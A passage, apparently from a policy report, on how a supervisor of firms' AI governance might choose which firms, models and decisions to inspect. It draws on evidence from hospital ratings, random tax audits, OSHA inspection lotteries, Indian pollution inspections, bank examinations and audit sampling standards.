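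In the three highest risk bands, 39 of 50 inspections (78%) ended in one of the two poor ratings, compared with 43 of 53 (81%) in the three lowest bands. An inspector who used the score to choose trusts would have found slightly fewer poor ones than an inspector who chose at random.

The score was a little more useful for finding the worst trusts. Six of the 27 trusts in the top risk band (22%) were rated Inadequate, compared with seven of the other 76 (9%), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the CQC had inspected only the top band, it would have missed more than half of the Inadequate trusts.

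Part of the difficulty was that poor ratings were common. About 80% of inspections led to one, so even a perfect risk score could have raised the hit rate only from 80% to 100%. If most firms have weak AI practice, supervisors will gain little from predicting which ones do. They will need to predict which firms' practice is bad enough to harm customers soon.

The equal weights might also have been to blame, so Allen, Walshe and colleagues estimated weights from the data in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (2019). They used 57 indicators for 120 trusts, fitted a model to the half that the CQC had inspected first, and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. The model was right for 100% of the first half but only 24% of the second, about what chance would give. With nearly as many indicators as trusts in the first half, it had fitted random variation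 in that group, a problem known as overfitting. Machine learning methods did no better. A supervisor of firms' AI practice with 60 inspection reports and a long questionnaire could easily make the same mistake. Choosing five or six indicators in advance and testing them on later inspections would be safer.

It isn't clear why the hospital indicators failed. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a bad ward may not show up in figures for a whole trust, that inspectors' ratings may be unreliable, or that the indicators and the inspectors may measure different things. All three could apply to AI. A bank can have good figures overall and one dangerous credit model, and two inspectors can disagree about whether a committee provides real oversight. Bank failure is easier to predict because a bank fails when it runs out of capital, which its accounts measure directly. AI governance probably has more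 in common with the quality of hospital care.

### Learning only from the firms inspected

The CQC's score could be tested this way because inspectors also visited trusts that had scored well. Most supervisors can't run this check. They know whether practice was weak only at the firms they visited, and they usually chose those firms because something about them looked risky. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the labels (the outcomes a model learns to predict) exist only for firms that somebody selected.

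Suppose 200 of the 400 firms build their own AI and 200 buy it from suppliers. Over five years, the supervisor inspects 145 of the builders and finds 15 of them weak. It inspects only five of the buyers, all after serious complaints, and finds four of them weak. A model trained on these inspections would estimate the risk at buyers as 80%, based on five unusual firms. If the supervisor instead counts every uninspected firm as sound, the risk at buyers appears to be 2%. The true figure could be 5% or 30%, and the supervisor can't tell which from the inspection records.

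The mistake can also reinforce itself. If the supervisor believes the 2% figure, it will send next year's inspectors to the builders again. They will find more weak builders, which will seem to confirm the old score. Neither more inspections of the same kind nor a more sophisticated model would correct the error.

Models of bank failure mostly avoid this problem, because a bank's failure becomes public whether or not examiners had visited it. Weak AI practice can continue for years without any public event, so a score for it would depend much more on inspection records.

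### Reserving some inspections for random choice

The remedy is to inspect some firms regardless of their score. The IRS already audits some taxpayers at random, and it uses the results to estimate underreported tax and to train the formula that helps it choose ordinary audits.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the tax authority to test whether a single programme of audits could both find underreported tax and estimate its total. They took random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, and simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results became available only after a delay, as they do in practice, so the first two years' choices were random under every method. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

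| How the 600 audits were chosen | Underreported tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Average error of the overall estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| All by predicted yield | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 90% by predicted yield, 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

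Choosing every audit by predicted yield found more than three times as much tax as choosing at random, but it gave a misleading estimate of underreporting across the population. Making a tenth of the audits random cut the error in that estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Adaptive bin sampling, the method that Henderson and colleagues developed, makes nearly all choices partly random. It first predicts the yield of each return and groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then draws a bin, with better odds for the riskier ones, and picks a return at random from that bin. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, so the tax authority can correct for having favoured risky ones. To do so, it divides each result by that return's chance of selection:

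Estimated total = Σ (result for unit i ÷ chance of selecting unit i)

The correction also works for the mixed design described earlier, in which the supervisor inspects 24 of the 40 top-ranked firms and six of the other 360, provided the firms are chosen at random within each group. A top-ranked firm then has a 60% chance of selection, so each weak one found counts as 1.67 weak firms in the estimate. A firm in the other group has a one-in-60 chance, so each weak one found counts as 60. If inspectors find six weak firms in the top group, the estimate for the industry is ten if they find none in the other group and 70 if they find one. The true number in the example is 20. The estimates would average 20 over many years, but the estimate for any one year is nearly useless.

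The table shows the same weakness in adaptive bin sampling. Its average error was tiny, but its estimates varied about twice as much between runs as those from fully random audits. Henderson and colleagues were able to reduce the spread to 24.5% by choosing audits more evenly, but this lowered the tax found by $1 million. The AI supervisor could similarly move four inspections from the top group to the rest. Each weak firm found in the rest would then count as 36 instead of 60, but the supervisor would visit about one fewer weak firm a year.

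Choosing a tenth of inspections at random may not be enough for a supervisor that carries out few. In the simulation, a tenth gave the tax authority 60 random audits a year, but it would give a supervisor with 30 inspections only three. The number of random inspections matters more than their share, so a small supervisor needs to choose a larger share at random or wait several years for results.

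Henderson and colleagues' results also count against the stronger claim that a risk score will stop identifying problems without random inspections. In the simulation, purely targeted audits found the most unpaid tax. But the targeted method started with data from two years of random audits, and the mix of returns changed each year, so the cases it selected stayed varied. An AI supervisor whose past inspections were all targeted would lack that initial random data. Random selection would also let the supervisor measure whether inspections improve firms, which is difficult when the inspected firms already differed from the rest.

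Random inspections impose work on well-run firms. More than half of the random audits in the simulation found almost nothing, compared with 37% of the targeted ones. A supervisor could reduce this burden by giving every randomly chosen firm the same short inspection first and extending it only if something looks wrong.

### The neglect of low-rated firms

Even with six random visits a year, most low-rated firms would go decades without one. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, point out that regulators tend to concentrate on high risks, although low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what they regulate. In the 400-firm example, the 360 firms outside the top group include half of the weak ones.

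Scoring firms one at a time can also hide a risk they share. Suppose 50 small lenders, each with 5,000 customers, buy the same credit model. Each gets the lowest grade for impact, but a fault in the model could affect 250,000 people. The supervisor would do better to score the supplier's model itself, counting the customers of every lender that uses it, and examine it once.

However, not all low-rated firms need inspections. In a companion article, Black and Baldwin propose sorting sites or activities by the nature of the risk and the nature of the firm, and choosing a response for each combination. The options include inspections, information campaigns and regulatory controls, according to LSE, where both worked. A small insurer that wants to comply but doesn't know how might need only a template for an AI inventory. Another that has ignored two letters about its claims model needs a desk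 review, even if its score is low.

Environmental regulators had commissioned the research and readily adopted the idea, according to *Risk based regulation*, a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The environment agencies for England and Scotland used the framework to review how they regulated small sewage discharges, including septic tanks. The Scottish agency also applied it to petrol stations and dry cleaners. LSE credits the resulting strategies with making pollution and other emergencies less likely, but it has an interest in presenting its own research as a success.

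Four years before the article, the FSA had responded differently to criticism of its risk-based supervision. After Northern Rock, it announced improvements aimed at firms rated high-impact, according to InsureReinsure. Its board also reaffirmed its general approach and stressed that firms' own boards and managers were primarily responsible for them, according to the press release published by Mondo Visione. Prioritising high-impact firms is reasonable for an authority worried about the next large bank failure, but it does little for the customers of small firms.

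A supervisor that can't afford to visit these firms could at least put an expiry date on low-risk ratings. Bank examiners' ratings lost much of their value after two quarters, and a firm can buy a new AI model faster than most banks can use up their capital. The supervisor could require firms with low-risk ratings to confirm every six months which decisions about customers involve AI. If a firm had started using AI for another decision, or didn't reply, its rating would lapse and the supervisor would have to review it again.

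## Experiments and natural experiments on inspections

Choosing the right firms to inspect only matters if inspections lead firms to improve. A visit may improve the firm that receives it, and the prospect of a visit may improve firms that never get one. Researchers have measured both effects on workplace injuries and have also studied inspections of banks and polluting factories. In the best studies, inspectors visited sites chosen at random.

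### What theory predicts

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty. Suppose proper monitoring of its credit model would cost a firm $100,000 a year, and the firm faces a $400,000 fine if an inspector finds that it doesn't do this. With 30 random inspections a year among 400 firms, the chance of a visit is 7.5% and the expected fine is $30,000. A firm that thinks only about money won't pay for monitoring. To change its mind, the supervisor would have to raise the fine above $1.3 million or inspect more than 100 firms a year.

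Winston Harrington, another economist, showed in 1988 how a supervisor could get more compliance without either step. In his model, a firm that fails an inspection goes on a watch list, where inspections are more frequent, and gets off the list by passing one. A firm on the list therefore has two reasons to comply, to avoid a fine and to escape the extra inspections.

Suppose the supervisor inspects 5% of ordinary firms and 15% of firms on the watch list each year, and inspectors never make mistakes. The population settles at 300 ordinary firms and 100 on the list. Each group gets 15 inspections a year, and each year 15 firms join the list and 15 leave it. A firm that never monitors its model ends up on the list permanently and pays an average of $60,000 a year in fines. A firm that monitors only while it is on the list spends a quarter of its time there and pays an average of $40,000 a year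 in fines and monitoring costs. Because this is cheaper, the 100 firms on the list at any time comply. None would comply if the supervisor spread the same 30 inspections evenly across all 400 firms.

The method still leaves the other 300 firms out of compliance. It also works only if firms know that the list exists and how to get off it. And a firm can stop monitoring a model the day after it passes inspection, which is much easier than removing a filter from a chimney.

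Theory also predicts that firms will prepare for a check they expect, but only for what it covers. *Stressed Banks?* found that banks did this when the European Central Bank announced a review of large banks' asset quality. The banks under review cut their holdings of riskier securities, especially the riskiest, and bought risky securities again after the review. They did not return to riskier lending in the same way, so part of the change lasted. A firm that expects an AI inspection in May could similarly take its least reliable chatbot offline in April and bring it back in June.

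### Random safety inspections in California

The strongest evidence on the effects of inspections comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

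Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that injury rates tend to fall after a sudden spike anyway, so simply comparing rates before and after a visit would credit inspectors with a decline that would have happened without them. The same would be true of AI. A firm whose chatbot has just misinformed thousands of customers will probably have fewer such failures the next year, whether or not a supervisor inspects it.

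After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true effect on the number of injuries could be as small as about 2%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove firms out of business.

Levine and colleagues measured injuries using insurance claims for injured workers, which avoided a problem with firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find that a log is incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Likewise, an AI supervisor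 that orders a bank to log its AI incidents should expect the bank to report more of them the next year, and should not take the increase as a sign that the visit failed.

The study was not a full experiment because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample and had to build their own comparison group. The Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason. Its reviewers noted that the comparison group might include firms that the agency had selected but inspectors then decided not to visit. If inspectors skipped firms that looked safe, the two groups were less alike than they seem.

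### A national lottery for inspections

A later study had access to the inspection lists from Site-Specific Targeting, a programme run from 1999 to 2014 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Each year OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rates from two years earlier and put about 3,500 of the worst on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software picked that many workplaces at random.

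Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to compare workplaces the software had picked with others on the same list. Their sample came from the 2001 to 2010 lists and contained 6,977 selections and 9,164 non-selections. They estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They valued the benefit to society at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

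The 9% estimate is less certain than it looks. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance. It found that selection by lottery reduced serious injuries by 3%, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). An actual visit should have a larger effect than selection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and did reach about a quarter of the others within the next three years. Correcting for both helps explain why the later estimate was higher. It is reasonable to conclude that the visits helped, but a supervisor that needs a figure for a budget request should not rely on 9%.

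Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the threat of an inspection was enough to reduce injuries. A workplace with an injury rate just above the cut-off for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to get a visit than one just below it, although the two were otherwise nearly identical. Among workplaces near the cut-offs that did not get a visit, those above and below had about the same number of injuries the following year. The most precise comparison suggests that the threat is unlikely to have reduced injuries by more than about 5%.

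This can be reconciled with Becker, because people can't respond to a risk they don't know about. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The cut-offs also changed from year to year and depended on old data, so a manager could hardly work out where the workplace stood. The secrecy had an advantage too, because Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces had adjusted their reported injuries to stay just below a cut-off. A supervisor of AI has to make a similar choice. If it publishes its criteria, more firms may improve before a visit, but some will improve only their answers to the questions that count.

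### Choosing workplaces by what a visit would change

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had picked workplaces differently.

| How OSHA would choose workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Highest injuries predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.1 times as many |
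| Largest reduction in injuries predicted from a visit | 2.2 times as many |

The simplest rule in the table achieves three quarters of the possible gain. As Conversable Economist points out, injury rates vary from year to year, so a workplace that had one bad year may already have fixed the problem. Four bad years in a row are less likely to be bad luck. An AI supervisor with no data scientists could apply the same idea by giving more weight to a weakness that appears in three successive questionnaires than to one embarrassing incident.

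The last rule in the table targets the firms where an inspection would change the most, which a normal risk score doesn't measure. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) argue in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that regulators should choose firms this way, and that these may not be the firms with the worst conditions. For example, suppose neither of two lenders monitors its credit models. One has staff who could start monitoring next month if the board told them to, while the other is about to be sold and will do nothing until the sale is complete. The second may have the higher risk score, but a visit to the first would probably protect more customers this year. In the OSHA data, the rule based on predicted injuries did almost as well as the last rule. That is encouraging for AI supervisors, who can't yet predict how firms will respond to a visit.

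These gains are estimates from past data, and OSHA did not test the rules in the field. Johnson and colleagues checked whether the gains depended on training their models on results OSHA could not have known at the time. For the lists from 2007 to 2010, models that used only earlier data gave similar gains.

All three rules also depend on recorded injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) described University of Pennsylvania research on the weaknesses of targeting by injury rate. This method sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules, and it overlooks firms that underreport injuries or expose workers to dangers that have not yet caused serious harm. Many firms with weak AI practice probably resemble this last group. For example, a credit model that nobody has checked for two years may not have led to any complaints.

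### Extra inspections of Indian factories

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat had strict limits on pollution but too few inspectors to visit plants as often as the rules required. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections and left the other 479 under the existing system, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that ran the fieldwork.

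The regulator guaranteed each plant in the first group a visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That averages about three visits a year, more than twice as many as plants in the comparison group received. The regulator's staff could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

The plants in the first group complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. They then modeled how the regulator allocated its own inspections, using the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times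 as much as the same number of random ones.

The experiment itself shows only that many extra random visits achieved little. The threefold difference comes from the model, so it is right only if the model describes the regulator's behaviour well. The inspectors' judgement was useful but far from accurate. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

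Penalties may also be part of the explanation. Indian law allowed the regulator to close a plant or cut off its electricity and water, but these are drastic steps for a moderate violation. If a visit to a moderate polluter rarely leads to any punishment, doubling the number of visits barely changes the expected penalty in Becker's formula.

### Discretion, rules and random choice

The Gujarat study favours letting inspectors choose, but the OSHA study suggests that a statistical rule could do much better than an existing programme. In California, visits chosen at random seem to have worked well. These results are easier to reconcile because the studies made different comparisons. Duflo and colleagues compared inspectors' judgement with chance, while Johnson and colleagues compared a rule based on two-year-old injury rates with better rules and did not test whether inspectors could have done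 better than any of them.

Inspectors' discretion works better when they know more about the sites, and inspectors in the two countries also knew very different amounts. An official who visits the same factory ten times a year will learn which managers switch off the filters at night. OSHA and its state partners visit less than 1% of workplaces a year, so their inspectors have probably never seen most of the sites on a list.

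The value of an additional visit also differed between the two studies. Many of the Gujarat plants already had regular inspections, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more. OSHA's visits came after a long gap, because it excluded workplaces that had received a comprehensive safety inspection in the previous two or three years. An inspection is probably more likely to reveal a hazard, such as a missing machine guard, if it is the first in years than if it is the fourth that year.

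An AI supervisor is closer to OSHA's position in most respects, since it will visit few firms and rarely return soon. But large banks and insurers also have supervisors who regularly meet their managers about other matters. One of these supervisors may have noticed that a bank has replaced its head of model validation twice in a year, which would not appear in any score. The supervisor may also be too fond of the bank, or know almost nothing about its AI despite knowing its balance sheet thoroughly. If the authority asked for a written reason whenever someone added a firm to the inspection list or removed one, it could at least compare these choices with the score's rankings after a few years.

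The Gujarat result also allows a rough estimate of how much benefit is lost by making some inspections random. Suppose a well-chosen visit improves practice three times as much as a random one. Thirty chosen visits would then achieve as much as 90 random ones. The mixed design from earlier sections, with 24 chosen visits and six random ones, would achieve as much as 78 random visits, a loss of 13%. That is a reasonable loss to accept in order to find out whether the supervisor chooses well. A supervisor that made half of its visits random would lose a third of the benefit, which is harder to justify.

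### Surprise inspections at banks

Financial supervisors seldom let researchers assign inspections at random, so most of the evidence from banking comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident causes supervisors to treat otherwise similar banks differently.

In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) studied unexpected inspections of Italian banks. The choice of banks was close to random, so inspected and uninspected banks should have had similar loans beforehand. After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their loans as non-performing, meaning that borrowers had stopped repaying as agreed. Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that banks tend to misreport their losses and keep lending to struggling firms unless somebody checks. Lending fell temporarily after the inspections. According to a later version of the paper, the banks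 also changed their lending policies, beyond correcting the loans that inspectors had questioned.

In the Italian study, banks described their loans too favourably until an inspector arrived, even though banks have reported bad loans to supervisors for decades under detailed definitions, and supervisors can compare the figures with borrowers' payments. Firms' questionnaire answers about their AI controls could easily be less accurate, because the definitions are looser and there are fewer external checks.

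*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* examined two special inspection programmes in Portugal, whose timing and intrusiveness largely surprised the banks. Inspectors reviewed loans to construction and real estate firms in mid-2012, and loans in all sectors in mid-2013. The study tested whether banks stopped refinancing "zombie" firms, which are unlikely to repay their loans and survive only because banks keep lending to them.

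A zombie firm might lose credit because its business got worse or because its bank was cutting all lending. To account for both possibilities, the study compared loans to the same firm from different banks in the same quarter, and loans from the same bank to different firms. It also controlled for the usual relationship between each firm and each bank. The estimated effect of an inspection was therefore the change in how inspected banks treated zombie firms, relative to other banks. Inspected banks became 20% less likely to refinance a zombie firm, and more of these firms soon defaulted.

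In an earlier version of their paper, Degryse, Bonfim and colleagues reported that banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. If that is right, a bank that learned its construction loans were too generous would not have applied the lesson to its restaurant loans. The earlier version is weaker evidence than the published one, but the finding fits the prediction that firms respond to what inspectors check. An AI inspection that covers only a firm's credit model may therefore lead to no change in its claims model. Inspectors could test this by returning a year later and asking about a model they had not examined the first time.

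Supervisors can also influence banks without visiting them. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2017) studied an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance, which relies on data that banks send in. Banks under lighter surveillance made more use of accounting choices that made their profits look better or steadier. Their market value also fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. In Brazil, the central bank uses software to look for problems in banks' data, and supervisors follow up what it finds. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) found that these follow-ups led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported, and to lend less to weak borrowers. Both studies suggest that a desk review can change behaviour if firms know that someone reads the data and will ask about it.

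### Examiners who disagree

The comparisons so far do not account for who carries out the inspection. American banking provides an unusually good test of whether this matters. State and federal authorities share supervision of state-chartered banks, and take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank.

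The comparison is credible because the schedule determines which examiner a bank gets next. If banks could choose, weak ones would pick the more lenient examiner, and the difference in ratings would partly reflect differences between the banks. Under the rotation, the examiner changes while the bank, its managers and most of its loans stay the same. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered the years 1996 to 2010 and was limited to banks with assets below $10 billion and one of the three best ratings on the five-point scale.

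Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during the federal turns, so they reacted to who was in charge. The rotation doesn't show which examiners were right, because federal examiners could have been too strict. But Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more lenient supervision had more bank failures and more problem banks, which suggests that leniency did some harm. They attribute part of the difference to the characteristics of supervisory staff and to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

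Bank examiners have a common rating scale, long training and extensive data on the loans they judge. Inspectors of AI practice have less of all three, so they probably don't agree with each other more than bank examiners do. Suppose one team inspects 15 insurers and finds six weak ones, while another inspects 15 banks and finds three. The supervisor may conclude that insurers are twice as likely to have weak AI practice, when the first team is just stricter. If the supervisor then trains a risk score on these results, it will direct more inspections to insurers for years.

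Disagreement between inspection teams also undermines Harrington's watch list. A firm that expects a lenient team next year has little reason to improve now, because it will probably get off the list anyway. Supervisors can reduce the problem by mixing the teams across industries and having both teams grade the same few case files each year. If one team calls a committee's minutes adequate and the other worthless, the authority should settle what "adequate" means before the next round of visits.

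### Measuring the effect on AI practice

None of the studies described here involved AI. They measured outcomes such as workers' injury claims, chimney smoke and loan defaults, which can be recorded whether or not an inspector visits, so researchers could compare visited and unvisited sites on the same measure. An AI supervisor lacks such outcomes, because weak AI governance may cause no visible harm for years.

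A supervisor could instead compare visited and unvisited firms on the measure suggested earlier for thematic reviews, the share of firms that have tested all their customer-facing models in the past year. It would check the test reports in the same way in both groups. This is a weaker outcome than injuries, because a firm can run a poor test just so it can report having done one.

The other difficulty is that an AI supervisor would have few firms to compare. The OSHA study had more than 16,000 observations and still produced an uncertain estimate. Suppose a supervisor ranks its firms by risk, chooses 24 of the top 40 by lottery for inspection, and uses the other 16 for comparison. Suppose also that inspection raises a firm's chance of having tested all its models a year later from 40% to 60%. That would be a much larger effect than OSHA's, but the supervisor would have only about a one-in-four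 chance of getting a statistically significant result. Pooling five years of such lotteries would raise that chance to about 80%, provided that each year's list contained different firms and the effect stayed the same.

Several supervisors could get an answer sooner by running the same lottery and pooling their results. In the American insurance pilot, the states chose which insurers to question, so researchers can't separate the effect of the questions from the states' reasons for choosing those insurers. In a later round, each state could fix this by listing the insurers it wants to examine and drawing lots to decide which to examine first.

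## Sampling files, models and decisions inside one firm

Inspectors at a firm must choose what to examine, just as the supervisor had to choose which firms to inspect, but they have more to choose from. A lender's credit model may decide more applications in a week than an inspection team can read during its visit, so the team has to judge the model from a small sample of its decisions. Auditors have long sampled invoices and payments in this way, and most of their rules work for AI too.

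### How auditors sample

An auditor starts by defining the population, the whole set of items that the conclusion will cover. For a credit model, this could be every application it decided between January and June. If OCC examiners leave items that a bank's internal auditors have already tested out of the population, they can draw conclusions only about the rest.

Next, the inspector decides what counts as a fault. It could be a wrong decision, such as the refusal of an applicant who met the lender's criteria, or a broken procedure, such as a missing human review. One can occur without the other. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of the required approval but is still proper. Similarly, a loan that skipped human review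 may be sound, and a reviewer may have approved an unfair refusal.

Inspectors should count different faults separately. In an OCC example, examiners check 230 mortgages against three laws and find two breaches of the first, one of the second and none of the third. They calculate a separate upper limit on the breach rate for each law. At 90% confidence, the limits are 2.3%, 1.7% and 1% respectively.

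The auditor then chooses a confidence level and a tolerable rate, which is the highest fault rate that would still be acceptable. If the auditor expects to find no faults, these two choices determine the sample size through the formula given earlier. An OCC examiner needs 22 items to rule out a fault rate of 10% with 90% confidence, 59 to rule out 5% with 95% confidence, and 459 to rule out 1% with 99% confidence. The OCC tells examiners to be stricter when faults could do more harm to customers or when the bank manages its risks badly. A model that refuses loans should get a stricter test than one that sorts incoming emails.

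The items have to be drawn at random. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes the Irish edition of an auditing standard on sampling used in many countries. Under the *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), auditors can't base statistical conclusions on items they picked haphazardly, even if they tried to avoid bias. They can rarely use a block of consecutive items either, because neighbouring items tend to be alike. For example, 59 loan decisions from one Monday morning might all come from the same broker.

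If the firm can't produce the records for a selected item, and no other evidence can replace them, the auditor counts the item as a fault. Otherwise a firm could improve its results by losing files. If the logs are missing for three of 59 loan decisions, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 5% to about 13%, even if the other 56 decisions have no faults.

Finally, the auditor projects the results to the population. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. If the faults have something in common, the auditor can also extend the check to every item with that feature. An inspector who finds two wrong refusals, both of self-employed applicants, should look at the other self-employed applicants. The inspector needn't do all of this work, because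 the OCC expects the bank to use its own resources to find out how far a problem extends.

Firms will often argue that a fault was a one-off. When auditors project the faults found in a sample onto the whole population, IAASA lets them leave one out only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after further tests have shown with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. Inspectors have even more reason to doubt the one-off argument when the fault is in software, since a model that mishandles one unusual application will normally mishandle the next one like it.

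### Judgement, counts and money

Inspectors often want to find problems quickly and don't need to estimate how common they are. They can then use a purposive sample, which the OCC calls judgmental. In one of its examples, examiners want to know whether a bank still treats doubtful loans as if they were earning interest normally. They pick 24 of 100 suspicious loans, including all four in the two riskiest categories, and find errors in those four and in one of the other 20. Applying the sample's 21% error rate to all 100 loans would suggest 21 wrong loans. If the examiners had picked the other 20 at random within each category, the best estimate would be nine. Because they used their judgement, they can report only that they sampled 24 loans and found five errors.

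Attribute sampling estimates how often a fault occurs. Every item has the same chance of selection, and the auditor records only whether each selected item has the fault. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for auditors of US federal agencies, starts with a sample of 45 items and allows no faults. A clean sample rules out a 5% fault rate with 90% confidence, since 0.95^45 is about 0.10.

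However, even a model that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 36% chance of failing this test. GAO also lists larger samples that allow a few faults and give the same confidence.

| Items sampled | Faults allowed | Chance that a system with a 1% fault rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 36% |
| 78 | 1 | 18% |
| 105 | 2 | 9% |

The auditor has to choose the row in advance. GAO tells auditors who find one fault in 45 items not to draw another 33 to reach the second row, because this gives the system two chances to pass. With two chances, a system with a 5% fault rate would pass about 14% of the time instead of 10%.

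Monetary-unit sampling estimates how much money is wrong by treating each dollar as an item. Suppose an insurer's claims model has set payments totalling $30 million, and the inspector wants to examine about 100 claims. The sampling interval is $300,000. The inspector picks a random dollar within the first $300,000 and every 300,000th dollar after it, then examines the claims that contain those dollars. A $500,000 claim is certain to be in the sample, while a $1,000 claim has a one-in-300 chance.

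GAO uses the same $300,000 interval to show how to project errors. A $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000, because every item that large is in the sample. A $1,000 item represents a whole interval, so a $100 error in it, or 10%, counts as 10% of $300,000, which is $30,000. The projected total is $80,000, which would be about 0.3% of the insurer's payments, before any allowance for sampling error.

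This method suits an inspector worried about overpayment but is a bad way to look for harm to customers. A claim that the model wrongly refused has a payment of zero, so the method cannot select it. The inspector could sample by the amount claimed instead of the amount paid, or draw an attribute sample of refusals.

### From the AI inventory to a few use cases

Before inspectors sample decisions, they have to choose which of the firm's AI use cases to examine. The obvious list to choose from is the AI inventory, but it may be incomplete, as the model register was at one firm in ASIC's review. Auditors look for gaps in a list by starting from a different source. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who suspects that a company has omitted some of its debts looks at payments made after year-end, because some of them will have settled debts that were never listed.

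An inspector can check the firm's AI inventory against sources that the people who compiled it didn't control. Procurement records list the software the firm pays for, so the inspector can draw 50 products at random, ask which contain AI, and check whether the inventory lists them. Network logs show which online AI services employees connect to, including free ones that leave no invoice. Interviews are the best way to find models that a team built for itself. An inspector will probably learn more from asking a claims handler to demonstrate an ordinary morning's work than from asking whether the team uses AI.

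These checks also give a rough estimate of how many use cases the inventory misses. Suppose the inventory lists 40 use cases, and the inspector independently finds 25, of which 20 are on the list. The inventory then seems to cover about 80% of the firm's AI use cases, which suggests a total of 50. The true total is probably higher, because software that went through procurement is easier for both the firm and the inspector to find. Tools missing from one list are therefore more likely to be missing from the other. The inspector should examine all five unlisted use cases, because they have probably bypassed the firm's controls as well as its inventory.

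An inventory of 40 use cases is too short for the usual sample sizes, and auditors often find other methods more efficient for small populations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out a design for national auditors of European Union regional and social funds that would suit such an inventory. They can divide spending into groups, audit every item in the high-value group and draw at least three items at random from each of the other groups. They can then check only a sample of the invoices for each item.

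For the firm with 40 listed use cases, an inspector could examine all four that make decisions about customers, plus three chosen at random from the 12 that advise staff and three from the 24 that do internal work. If one of the three advisory tools is badly controlled, the best guess is that four of the 12 are, but the true number could be anywhere from one to ten. The random picks are therefore useful mainly for checking whether the firm has classified its tools honestly.

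The inspector then samples decisions from the ten chosen use cases. Examining 59 decisions from each would mean 590 files, or about five weeks of work for one person at 20 minutes per file. Examining 59 from each of the four customer-facing use cases and 22 from each of the other six would reduce the total to 368 files and about three weeks.

### A clean sample of 100,000 loan decisions

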